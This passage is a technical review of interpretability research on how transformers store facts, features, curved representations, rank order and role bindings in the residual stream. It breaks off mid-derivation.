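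The plain sum cannot separate some sets of token pairs, so the MLP has to. Suppose a label's score is one number for the first token plus another for the second. For first tokens a and b and second tokens c and d, the scores of ac and bd then add up to the same total as those of ad and bc, so no threshold can accept ac and bd while rejecting ad and bc. Passing the score through a single ReLU neuron does not help, because the neuron never reverses the order of two inputs. Such patterns are common with random facts, so each label needs several neurons, and the labels have to share neurons if there are fewer neurons than labels.

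The researchers also measured how the number of facts grows with model size. They increased the width, the vocabulary, the number of labels and the MLP together. When they required 90 per cent accuracy, the number of facts grew as the 1.97 power of the width, so doubling the width nearly quadrupled it. This is close to what they expected, because the number of parameters grows as the square of the width m and specifying a label takes about log m bits, which leaves room for roughly m²/log m facts.

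That prediction was accurate, but it concerns the weights, not the residual stream. The stream carries only two tokens on any one input, however many facts the weights store. Storing more facts than it has dimensions therefore does not by itself mean that a model stores features in superposition. The experiment also does not show what would happen if only the stream became narrower, because everything grew together.

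A similar experiment did restrict the dimensions to force sharing. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, Boris the Brave (2025) trained a simple model to memorise a table of random bits. The model stored about 2 bits per parameter, with the solution spread fairly evenly over the neurons. The best construction Boris the Brave found stored 1.58 bits per parameter, so part of the trained model's method remained unexplained.

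### Writing the weights by hand

The 2026 memorisation researchers proposed a test of understanding based on this kind of gap. Passing it requires writing weights that store as many facts as a trained model does, without using gradient descent. In their attempt, they assigned each label a set of neurons and chose the embeddings so that these neurons are all inactive on the label's own facts. The neurons have negative weights to the label's score, so the correct label scores exactly zero, while most wrong labels have at least one active neuron and score below zero.

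At 90 per cent accuracy, the number of facts this method can store grows with width to the power of 1.93, almost as fast as in trained models, but trained models store about 9.7 times as many. When the researchers kept the handwritten embeddings and trained the output weights, the gap fell to about 3.5 times. Despite the similar growth rates, the mechanisms seem quite different, with trained models identifying labels by which neurons are active and the handwritten weights by which are silent.

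Other constructions come closer to the limits. In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs that match the information-theoretic limit for some embeddings. In preliminary tests, an adaptation of their method beat the handwritten weights on the two-token task but did much worse than trained weights. In Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), constructed MLPs need a number of parameters proportional to F log F to store F facts, which is the best possible rate for evenly spread embeddings. They come within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained MLPs. Hazy Research also notes that an MLP has a harder task inside a transformer than on its own, because attention gives it a noisy version of the vector it has to recognise. At this step, overlap in the stream could limit how many facts a model can use.

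AI agents have since found handwritten solutions that store about as many facts as trained models, and sometimes slightly more. Nobody has yet shown that the two work the same way. ARC thinks one likely reason so few researchers attempt "full understanding" is that it is unclear what the term means.

The failure of a narrow model is hard to interpret because training can fail to find a solution that the architecture allows. In one of the memorisation results, a version with normalisation, but without biases or a connection around the MLP, learned far fewer facts than similar versions. Another researcher reran the training and got at most 504 facts, but after they copied in weights from a model trained without normalisation, the same architecture labelled 672 correctly. The copied weights still worked because, without biases, normalisation multiplies all the scores by the same positive number,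 so it cannot change which label scores highest.

### Beliefs that outlast their use

For some tasks, theory specifies more exactly what the residual stream should contain. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens. The best way to predict its next token is to track the probability of each state, given the tokens so far. These probabilities are called a belief. In 2024, Shai and colleagues found that small transformers trained on token sequences from hidden Markov models encode beliefs linearly in the residual stream.

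In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) tracked this encoding during training on a process with three hidden states. Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so the beliefs fill a triangle and need only two dimensions. The transformer's parameter count of about 142,000 implies a residual stream of roughly 64 dimensions. The probabilities are also rarely zero, so they lack the sparsity that lets features share dimensions with little interference. In 16 models trained for 10 million steps, a linear probe recovered the beliefs with increasing accuracy as the models' predictions improved. In one model trained ten times longer, the probe's error later rose again and began to level off, which suggests that the model was converging on beliefs close but not identical to the ideal ones.

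The beliefs can be calculated from the process alone, so researchers predicted from theory what the stream would encode before examining it. But the stream had so many spare dimensions that the result provides little evidence about superposition. Farrugia-Roberts left the effect of width to future work.

Another extension of Shai and colleagues' work did vary the width. The experimenter added a coin flip that affects the hidden states for a while and then stops mattering. The trained transformer kept the result of the flip long after it stopped being useful for prediction. Removing the coin's direction from the residual stream while the coin still mattered sharply raised the loss, but removing it later had no effect on accuracy.

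Narrowing the stream alone did not make the models drop this information, probably because attention can recompute the result from the earlier tokens, which remain available however narrow the stream is. The models began to lose the information only when the experimenter combined a narrow stream with many coins over six successive periods, and they lost the oldest coins first.

This fits the toy autoencoder in one respect, since a useless feature doesn't raise the training loss there until it interferes with a useful one. But all expired coins are equally useless, so importance cannot explain why the model drops the oldest first. The experiment also did not measure whether the coins' directions overlapped, and a narrow model could drop old information with or without superposition.

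### A task that needs little sharing

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced it to a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, and a second marker after which the model must give the other name. The six names and two markers make eight kinds of token, and there are 60 possible sequences. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP or normalisation.

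Eight token types could each have a perpendicular direction, but the stream also has to hold position vectors. The 18 combinations of six names and three positions span at most eight dimensions, so they just fit in the stream. The vectors for the markers then have to overlap with them, but the markers' vectors are the same on every input and carry no information about the names.

A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. Its head could write to all eight dimensions, so a lack of width does not explain the failure. With two heads of four dimensions each, the model solved the task perfectly. One head attends about equally to the first two names and writes roughly their sum, and the other writes roughly their difference:

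(correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong) = 2 × correct

The wrong name cancels out. In the trained model, the two heads' roles are less separate, because the second head also writes some of the sum. Each head has to pass six names through four dimensions, so the names share directions inside the heads even if they hardly need to in the residual stream.

A model with two layers and one head per layer also solved the task, but used the same eight dimensions differently. Its first layer gathers information that determines where the second layer attends and what it copies. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second layer's queries, accuracy fell by about 100 per cent. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93 per cent, and removing it from the keys by about 27 per cent. The two models had the same task and width but learned different circuits, and this difference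 could not have been predicted from the number of features and dimensions.

Adhikari worked out both circuits after training and never varied the width of the residual stream. Giving each of the two heads in the one-layer model six dimensions, enough for every name to have its own, would test whether sharing dimensions inside the heads shapes the solution. If it does, the split into a sum and a difference should change, but if the split comes from having two attention patterns, it should stay.

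## Features on single neurons and features on curves

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, and its basic formula gives each feature a single direction. But several groups now report that most neurons in large language models are easier to interpret than earlier studies suggested, and others have found quantities that lie along curves rather than a single direction.

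### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. In models such as Qwen3-32B, an open language model, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and each sign is called a "neuron pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and the auditors could not yet explain the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

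Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to neurons that pick up related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The most direct evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered coarser categories, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated things, while neurons in larger versions separated many kinds of car.

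The toy autoencoder behaved differently when it ran out of capacity, but its features were usually independent, so no coarser category could replace them. When Elhage and colleagues made features correlated and dense, the networks merged them too. The two results may therefore differ because of the data, not because either is wrong.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single computational role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model distinguished passages on which the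 neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely contains what a neuron responds to.

The sparsity result also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Anyone interpreting the largest model therefore has many more active neurons to follow, even if each one has a clear meaning. The study did not test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

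*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, which include prompts about the authorship of the fourth Gospel and about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it adds the name "John" to the stream in both cases.

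This is a different measure from Cammarata's, and neither excludes a simple form of superposition. Suppose a neuron's activation is f₁ − f₂, where the two features are unrelated and rarely occur together. Each pole then represents one feature, and the neuron almost never expresses both at once, yet it stores two features in one dimension, like the opposite pair in the toy autoencoder. Ruling this out would require comparing the two poles of the same neuron.

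Neurons can still be useful units even if some of them work this way. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoder latents do. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task.

### How far this bears on the residual stream

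Neuron axes matter because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The rotated network computes a different function, so training can favor features that line up with particular neurons. The residual stream has no preferred axes of this kind, so finding neurons that each respond to a single feature is not evidence that individual coordinates of the stream are meaningful.

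They do provide some information about the directions in the stream, however. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors to steer models' behaviour about as well as trained methods could. They had also moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A neuron with a single function therefore provides a candidate feature direction, with no need to train a sparse autoencoder.

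Anthropic's one-layer language model has 1,024 neurons and 256 stream dimensions, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be perpendicular. Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, some pair of output directions would have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.054, by the Welch bound. In deeper models, the neurons of every layer write to the same stream. If each neuron represents one distinct feature and later layers can tell these features apart, the stream holds them in superposition.

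The argument is weaker if many neurons have nearly the same function. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. The number of distinct features could then be much smaller than the number of neurons. But superposition in the stream would be unnecessary only if there were fewer distinct features than dimensions, and none of these studies shows that.

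In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes the middle position and expects this kind of compression in the stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs it more. Another is that interference would build up too much if both used it, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the compression saved. The expectation applies to networks near full capacity and is drawn partly from toy models, but it fits the current evidence better than treating neurons and the stream as a single question.

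There is less evidence about neurons in small transformers. The new measurements come mainly from models with billions of parameters, while *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats the neurons of its one-layer transformer as polysemantic.

### Character counts on a curve

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains and determine whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

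Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe on the stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count as the coefficient of one direction. A linear probe can also succeed on a curve if the count rises steadily along some direction.

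Ten features cover the curve. They come from a learned dictionary that is similar to a sparse autoencoder but trained across layers. For example, one feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features are active at once, and mixing the two or three active directions approximates the points in between.

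The model uses this subspace. Removing it had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for a different count. Doing this only in the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A single direction would make the count hard to use. To keep 150 counts apart by more than the noise, the largest would need a very long vector, and normalisation would then squeeze the long vectors into nearly the same direction. Comparing the count i with a line width k is also a problem. On two straight lines their inner product is proportional to ik, which simply grows with both. On a circle, with the count at angle iθ and the width at angle kθ, an attention head can rotate one by an offset ε and obtain

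cos((k − i − ε)θ)

which peaks when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. The curve in Haiku is more complicated than a circle, but several of its heads do essentially this, each with a different offset. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and their sum separates the two.

The curve also has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart have negative inner products, and those further still have positive ones again. A simplified case shows where this comes from. Imagine many points on a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. This needs many dimensions. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the constant part of the similarity pattern and its two slowest waves. If these have equal weight, the similarity of two points at angle θ is

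(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

The similarity between two points on the curve falls from 1 to 0 when they are 72 degrees apart, reaches −1/4 near 104 degrees, and rises to 1/5 on the opposite side of the circle. The unwanted similarities result from using only five dimensions. In Haiku, the softmax in the attention heads largely suppresses their effect.

This arguably makes superposition the wrong description, because the model tracks one variable and the dictionary has cut a continuous curve into ten pieces. Every token on a line has a character count, so the subspace is active almost all the time, whereas superposition relies on features being absent from most inputs. Gurnee and colleagues say that this makes the subspace less suited to superposition with other features. A list of ten directions also hides the rotation that explains how the model finds the end of a line.

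However, there are ten features in only six dimensions. Each feature is active over a limited range, and their directions overlap. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions and read the ringing as interference between the features. The second description seems sound if one doesn't treat the features as independent. Neighbouring features are active together because they describe nearby counts, much as neighbouring months share a circle in the Wikipedia autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues.

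The vector's direction along the curve gives the count, and its length in the subspace gives the model's confidence. The curve therefore meets Olah's criterion that stretching a vector should express more of the same feature.

It is not yet clear how common such curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for them in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric size. They found one-dimensional curves tiled by features when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens' identities. Tasks that required combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, gave higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Haiku's character count lies on such a curve even though it combines information across positions, so this division cannot hold for every model.

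### Features that need several dimensions

Engels and colleagues made the general case for such features. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Their best-known examples are the rings on which language models represent the days of the week and the months. The two coordinates of a point on a ring are not independent, since each restricts the other, and both are usually nonzero at once.

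This contradicts the claim that every feature has a single direction. Seven separate day directions would also leave out the order of the week. On a ring, a model can use that order to move forward two days by rotating. But even Hewitt (2026), who criticizes the hypothesis in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describes the rings as richer structure that is still linearly decodable. Olah, writing on Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, expected that most work in the field could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change.

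The formula for the stream needs only a small change:

h = Σᵢ Vᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as a position on a ring, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the few dimensions in which the model writes it. The subspaces of different features can overlap and interfere just as single directions can, so a model could store thousands of rings in superposition.

Whether one ring is in superposition depends on what one counts as a feature. If seven equally common days are equally spaced around a circle, and each day is a feature that is either present or absent, then the seven features have overlapping directions in two dimensions. The best linear readout of any one day has an R² of only 1/3, but choosing the direction with the largest projection identifies the day every time. By the definition of Prieto and colleagues, these seven features are in superposition for a suitable nonlinear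 readout. If the feature is instead the position in the week, there is one two-dimensional feature and nothing for it to overlap with. The vectors are identical in both cases, so anyone who claims that a model stores more features than it has dimensions has to specify the features first.

### Rank order on a straight line

Small transformers can learn something simpler than a curve. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer models only on comparisons between neighbouring items in a hidden order, then tested them on all the other pairs. With 15 items, this gives 28 ordered pairs for training and 182 for testing. The residual stream had 32 dimensions, or 64 for longer orders.

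Accuracy on the training pairs reached its maximum almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the item embeddings moved towards a single line in rank order. For 15 items, the correlation between rank and position along the main axis was 0.96. The models were more confident about items further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments. However, the line and the accuracy deteriorated with further training, and Singh reported results from the checkpoint with the best test accuracy.

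Weight decay explains why a line might form. Let hᵢ be the embedding of item i, and suppose the model compares items by their scores sᵢ = w·hᵢ along a fixed direction w of length 1. Training requires neighbouring scores to differ by at least γ, while weight decay keeps the total squared length Σ‖hᵢ‖² small. Any part of hᵢ perpendicular to w adds length without helping the comparison, so the best solution removes it. For N items numbered from 0, this leaves

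hᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)w

With 15 items and γ = 1, the scores run from −7 to 7. Without weight decay, the models never formed the line.

In the trained models, the items at the ends were further apart than this formula predicts. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the calculation already includes that and still gives equal spacing. A better explanation is that the training loss keeps falling as a margin grows beyond γ. In the 15-item example, slightly widening a middle gap adds four times as much squared length as widening an end gap by the same amount, so weight decay should leave the end gaps larger.

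Singh's result counts against any account that gives each item its own feature direction. The stream had room for 15 perpendicular directions, but training still put the items on one line. In this task the useful feature is rank, and the items are its values. The result does not challenge superposition, which predicts that features share dimensions when there are too few for each to have its own. Encoding rank as the coefficient of a single direction is also the simplest form of linear representation.

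The difference in task explains much of the contrast with Haiku. Deciding which of two items comes first needs only the sign of a difference, while finding the end of a line of text requires detecting a particular small difference among many possible counts. However, normalisation is a problem for a straight-line encoding. If an item's vector were only sᵢw, dividing by its length would leave w or −w, which shows only which side of the centre the item is on. Singh's models also add a position vector to each item, and the ratio of the two can preserve the rank.

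Singh looked for the same geometry in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. For the digits, the first principal component mainly separated 0 from the rest, and rank had a correlation of about 0.81 with the second. For the months the correlation was 0.41, which could easily arise by chance with only 12 items. The correlation would also be weak if the months formed a ring. The directions for digits, months and size adjectives were nearly perpendicular, so the model does not seem to use one general direction for order. Singh did not intervene on any of these directions, so the results do not show whether the model uses them to compare items.

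## Storing who goes with what by using separate directions

A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." has to remember more than which names and cities appeared. Suppose it stored both facts in one vector by adding four feature directions:

h = Alice + Paris + Bob + London

The sum would be the same if Alice lived in London and Bob in Paris, so it does not show who lives where. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Making the directions perpendicular removes interference and lets a readout recover all four coefficients exactly, but those coefficients are the same for both pairings.

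Transformers avoid part of the problem because each token has its own vector, so "Alice" and "Paris" start at different positions. But attention copies information between positions, and a vector that holds information about several tokens has to record which information belongs to which token. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could do this, including additive matrix binding, which needs only sums of directions.

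### A matrix for each role

To store the ordered pair (x, y), leave x as it is and multiply y by a fixed matrix A before adding it:

r = x + Ay

For example, let Alice be (1, 0, 0, 0) and Bob (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A move the first two entries into the last two places. "Alice, then Bob" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and "Bob, then Alice" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Without A, both would be (1, 1, 0, 0).

Further roles each get their own matrix:

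r = x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + …

Each matrix works as a slot. To check whether the feature with direction vᵢ fills the second slot, a readout takes the inner product of r with A₂vᵢ. This works well if the matrices are random rotations and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, because the rotated directions are then also nearly perpendicular to the originals. The same method can store a tree if each parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its left and right children. A grandchild's vector is multiplied by two matrices, and since M₁M₂ generally differs from M₂M₁, the left child of a right child gets a different code from the right child of a left child.

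### How attention fills the slots

An attention head that attends entirely to token j adds OVxⱼ to the current position. If a second head attends to token k, the stream at position i becomes

xᵢ + O₁V₁xⱼ + O₂V₂xₖ

This is matrix binding, with O₁V₁ and O₂V₂ as the role matrices. Wattenberg and Viégas list three differences from the ideal version: real layers contain nonlinear steps such as normalisation, a head's matrix has low rank, and the matrices may not differ much from one another or from the identity matrix. If a head only shrank what it copied, a copied "Alice" would point in the same direction as the original and differ only in size. *Order by Scale* reports a small transformer that stores order through relative size.

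Slots can overlap. Two role matrices can write to the same dimensions of the residual stream, and reading one slot then picks up interference from the other. With random directions in 256 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 1/16. If one slot holds five active features, the other four disturb the reading of any one of them by about √4/16, or 0.125. A second slot with five more raises this to √9/16, or about 0.19. Trained language models have something like slots. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

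*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) compares attention to vector-symbolic architectures, which build structures out of long vectors. These architectures bind a role to a filler by combining their vectors, add up the bound pairs, and later use the role to recover its filler from the sum. In this reading, keys are roles, values are fillers, a query retrieves the fillers whose roles match it, and the residual stream adds up the results. The comparison works less well when keys overlap, when attention is spread over many tokens, or when one head does several jobs. It is also loose because attention multiplies each value by a single number, so the key does not become part of what the head writes. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so it gives a reason to look for such codes but no evidence that models use them.

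### One concept, several directions

Matrix binding gives each concept a different direction in each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these directions echo features. Suppose x and y are independently chosen sparse sums of the same m feature directions, v₁ to vₘ. A sparse autoencoder trained on x + Ay will probably learn 2m latents, because it treats v₁ to vₘ and Av₁ to Avₘ as unrelated directions. A list of three items would give each concept three directions.

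Echoes could also make models harder to steer. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. Let v be the direction for toxic content. A probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones would find Av. Subtracting Av might do little to the model's output if the next word depends mainly on whether the current token is toxic, which the model stores along v. The best direction for detecting a property would then differ from the best one for changing behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as plausible but speculative. They suggest testing whether a single matrix maps many latents onto their apparent duplicates.

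Whether echoes are duplicates depends on what counts as a feature. "Alice is the person who lives somewhere" and "Alice is the answer" are different properties of a text, so a model that gives them different directions fits the unmodified linear representation hypothesis. A plain list of latents would still omit the important fact that the same matrix connects every pair.

### Rules or separate entries

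A network could also learn an unrelated direction for every combination of item and role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for this with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. In one type of transformer, the decoder could see only the vector at the first position, so that vector had to hold the whole list. McCoy and colleagues approximated it with

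E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ stands for a letter and rᵢ for its place, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W maps the result to the network's dimensions. For any one place, W(f ⊗ r) is a linear function of f. The equation is therefore matrix binding with one matrix per place, plus a constant.

They then gave the decoder E in place of the network's own vector. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97 per cent for every architecture and task. An equation that left out position did poorly on these tasks, but worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order does not matter.

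McCoy and colleagues tested whether a common rule produced the combinations by withholding some of them, such as C in third place, while fitting the equation. The equation still predicted lists containing several withheld combinations far better than chance in every case except a transformer trained on interleaving. This is good evidence for a shared rule, because if each combination had its own unrelated direction, the others would have given no information about the missing ones. But it does not prove that the roles have separate directions, because the equation also allows one role's matrix to be a multiple of another's.

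### A transformer that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, traces binding through a complete circuit. A participant's write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*, has the same task, circuit and main figures, and gives more detail. The model is a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer, no MLP and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. It ends with a relation, an entity and a question mark, and the model must give the second entity from the matching fact. The question reverses the order of entity and relation so that the model cannot answer by continuing a repeated sequence, as an induction head would. The trained model answered every test prompt correctly.

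The first layer stores each fact at its comma. One head writes an address (the entity and relation that a question would mention), and the other writes the payload (the answer). Linear probes could recover the payload from the second head's output with 100 per cent accuracy, but not from the first head's, and could recover the exact combination of entity and relation from the first head's output every time. At the question mark, the first head writes the entity and relation from the question. The second layer compares these with the address at each comma and copies the payload from the best match. Both second-layer heads gave the correct comma the highest score in every test prompt.

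The researchers averaged the address vectors for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity e and relation r, and compared the averages with a sum:

address(e, r) ≈ μ + uₑ + vᵣ

Here μ is the same for all addresses, uₑ depends only on the entity, and vᵣ depends only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8 per cent of the variance between the averages.

Much of this is expected from the architecture. A first-layer head outputs a weighted average of vectors that each come from a single token and its position. If its attention weights stay about the same for every fact, its output has to be close to a sum. The head could not have learned 1,000 arbitrary address vectors, even if they would have worked better. The result shows how this model builds an address, but not whether a model with an MLP would also learn to use a sum. An MLP could combine the entity and relation in other ways.

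The researchers also tested whether the addresses control the answer. They copied an address matching the question onto the comma of a different fact. With two matching addresses, the model no longer clearly favoured either answer, as expected. When they also corrupted the address of the original fact, the model switched to the other fact's answer. The average difference between the logits of the two answers went from 24.46 in favour of the correct one to 24.49 in favour of the other. The second layer therefore finds facts by their addresses. The patches moved whole vectors, though, so they do not test the entity and relation parts separately. Replacing only uₑ and checking that the model retrieves a fact about another entity would test the entity part on its own.

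### What the sparse autoencoder recovered

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 latents on the address head's output and on the residual stream after the first layer. The autoencoders explained about 99.9 and 99.7 per cent of the variance in their inputs, and the model kept its full accuracy when it used the reconstructions. To measure how well single latents matched the variables, the researchers took the best latent for each value and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it detects with how often it is right when active, and is 1 for a perfect match.

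| Variable | Where | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity in the address | Address head | 0.585 |
| Relation in the address | Address head | 0.778 |
| Payload | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |

The payload was easy to find, but almost no latent represented a full address, even though a linear probe on the same stream identified the address every time.

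The low score for the full address is only weak evidence that the autoencoder failed. If the address is a sum, the ideal autoencoder would have separate latents for entities and relations, and none for their combinations. With 100 entities and 10 relations, which fits the figures in the write-up, a perfect latent for one entity would be active for ten different addresses. As a detector of any one of them, it would be right a tenth of the time and have an F1 of about 0.18, close to the measured 0.195. The autoencoder also had too few latents to give each address its own, since 1,000 addresses and 100 payloads would need 1,100.

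The linear probe does not need a direction for each combination either. It can score an address by adding an entity score and a relation score, and the correct combination has the highest total. The autoencoder's failure at the address head is more telling, because it did not cleanly recover the entity and relation even though nothing else was mixed in there.

### Tags and grids in larger models

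Large language models also seem to bind by adding vectors, though not always in the same way. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that an entity and its attribute each carry an added vector that works as a matching tag, so Alice and Paris can stay at their own positions. When Feng and Steinhardt switched the tags of two entities, accuracy fell from above 99 per cent to below 3 per cent, because the models paired each entity with the other's attribute.

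Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found an arrangement closer to the additive address. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for attributes such as "Berlin" form a grid along two main directions. One direction encodes the order in which the attribute's entity appears in the text, and the other encodes the order of its relation. Moving a vector across the grid changed how strongly the model predicted the attribute, and the prediction was strongest inside the correct cell. Unlike the small transformer's address, the grid encodes the order in which entities and relations appear rather than which ones they are.

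If roles have their own directions, a method that looks for only one direction per word should miss them. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, examined a part of the stream made up of word-linked directions, each chosen because it makes the model more likely to produce a particular token. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes on the full stream identified who did something to whom almost perfectly. Probes on the word-linked part alone did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same rank. This is consistent with separate role directions, but it does not show which matrices, if any, produce them.

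### How many directions binding needs

If any of T tokens can fill either of two ordered roles, matrix binding needs up to 2T directions, one for each token in each role. A separate direction for every ordered pair would take T². With 100 tokens, that is 200 directions versus 10,000. The fact-lookup model needs about 210 directions, with 100 for entities and 10 for relations in the address, and 100 for payloads. These could all be perpendicular in its 256 dimensions, so the model shows how binding works but not what happens when there are more directions than dimensions.

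A model can store 2T directions in fewer than 2T dimensions. If exactly one token fills each role, the stored vectors vary in at most 2(T − 1) independent ways, so two dimensions are enough for two tokens. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let A rotate the second token by 45 degrees. The second coordinate of x + Ay is then 0.71 if Alice comes first and 1.71 if Bob comes first, regardless of who comes second. The sum of the two coordinates is 2.41 if Alice comes second and 1 if Bob does. A threshold on each of these values recovers the order, even though the four directions overlap.

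With larger vocabularies, sparsity allows further compression, because only two of the 2T directions are active at once. Vompa's guarantee for random directions gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions are needed. With an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, about 159 dimensions are enough to store two active features out of 100, and 170 are enough for two out of 200. By this estimate, recording the order of two tokens from a vocabulary of 100 takes about 11 extra dimensions.

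## Storing order in the ratio between two token vectors

*Order by Scale*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports a small transformer that writes both tokens of an ordered pair along their ordinary directions but gives one a larger coefficient. The ratio between the two coefficients records the order, so the model doesn't need the extra directions used in matrix binding, which gives each token a different direction in each role.

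The model has attention heads but no MLP layers. A follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, describes the task as copying an ordered pair of tokens and notes that the model has no separate feature for order. Theorists had proposed many ways for networks to combine vectors, but few experiments had tested which ones transformers learn. Theoretical work had suggested direction-based methods such as matrix binding, but the trained model used a weighted sum.

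To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first controlled demonstration of a relative-magnitude code in an attention-only transformer. It shows that training can produce the code in a toy setting, but it is still unclear how common the code is. The researchers plan to remove the constraints on that setting and to look for the code in large language models. The code's strengths and weaknesses follow from simple arithmetic that applies to any model using it.

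### The readings for each order

Suppose one position attends to two earlier tokens, x and then y, and receives

h = a·v_x + b·v_y, with a > b > 0

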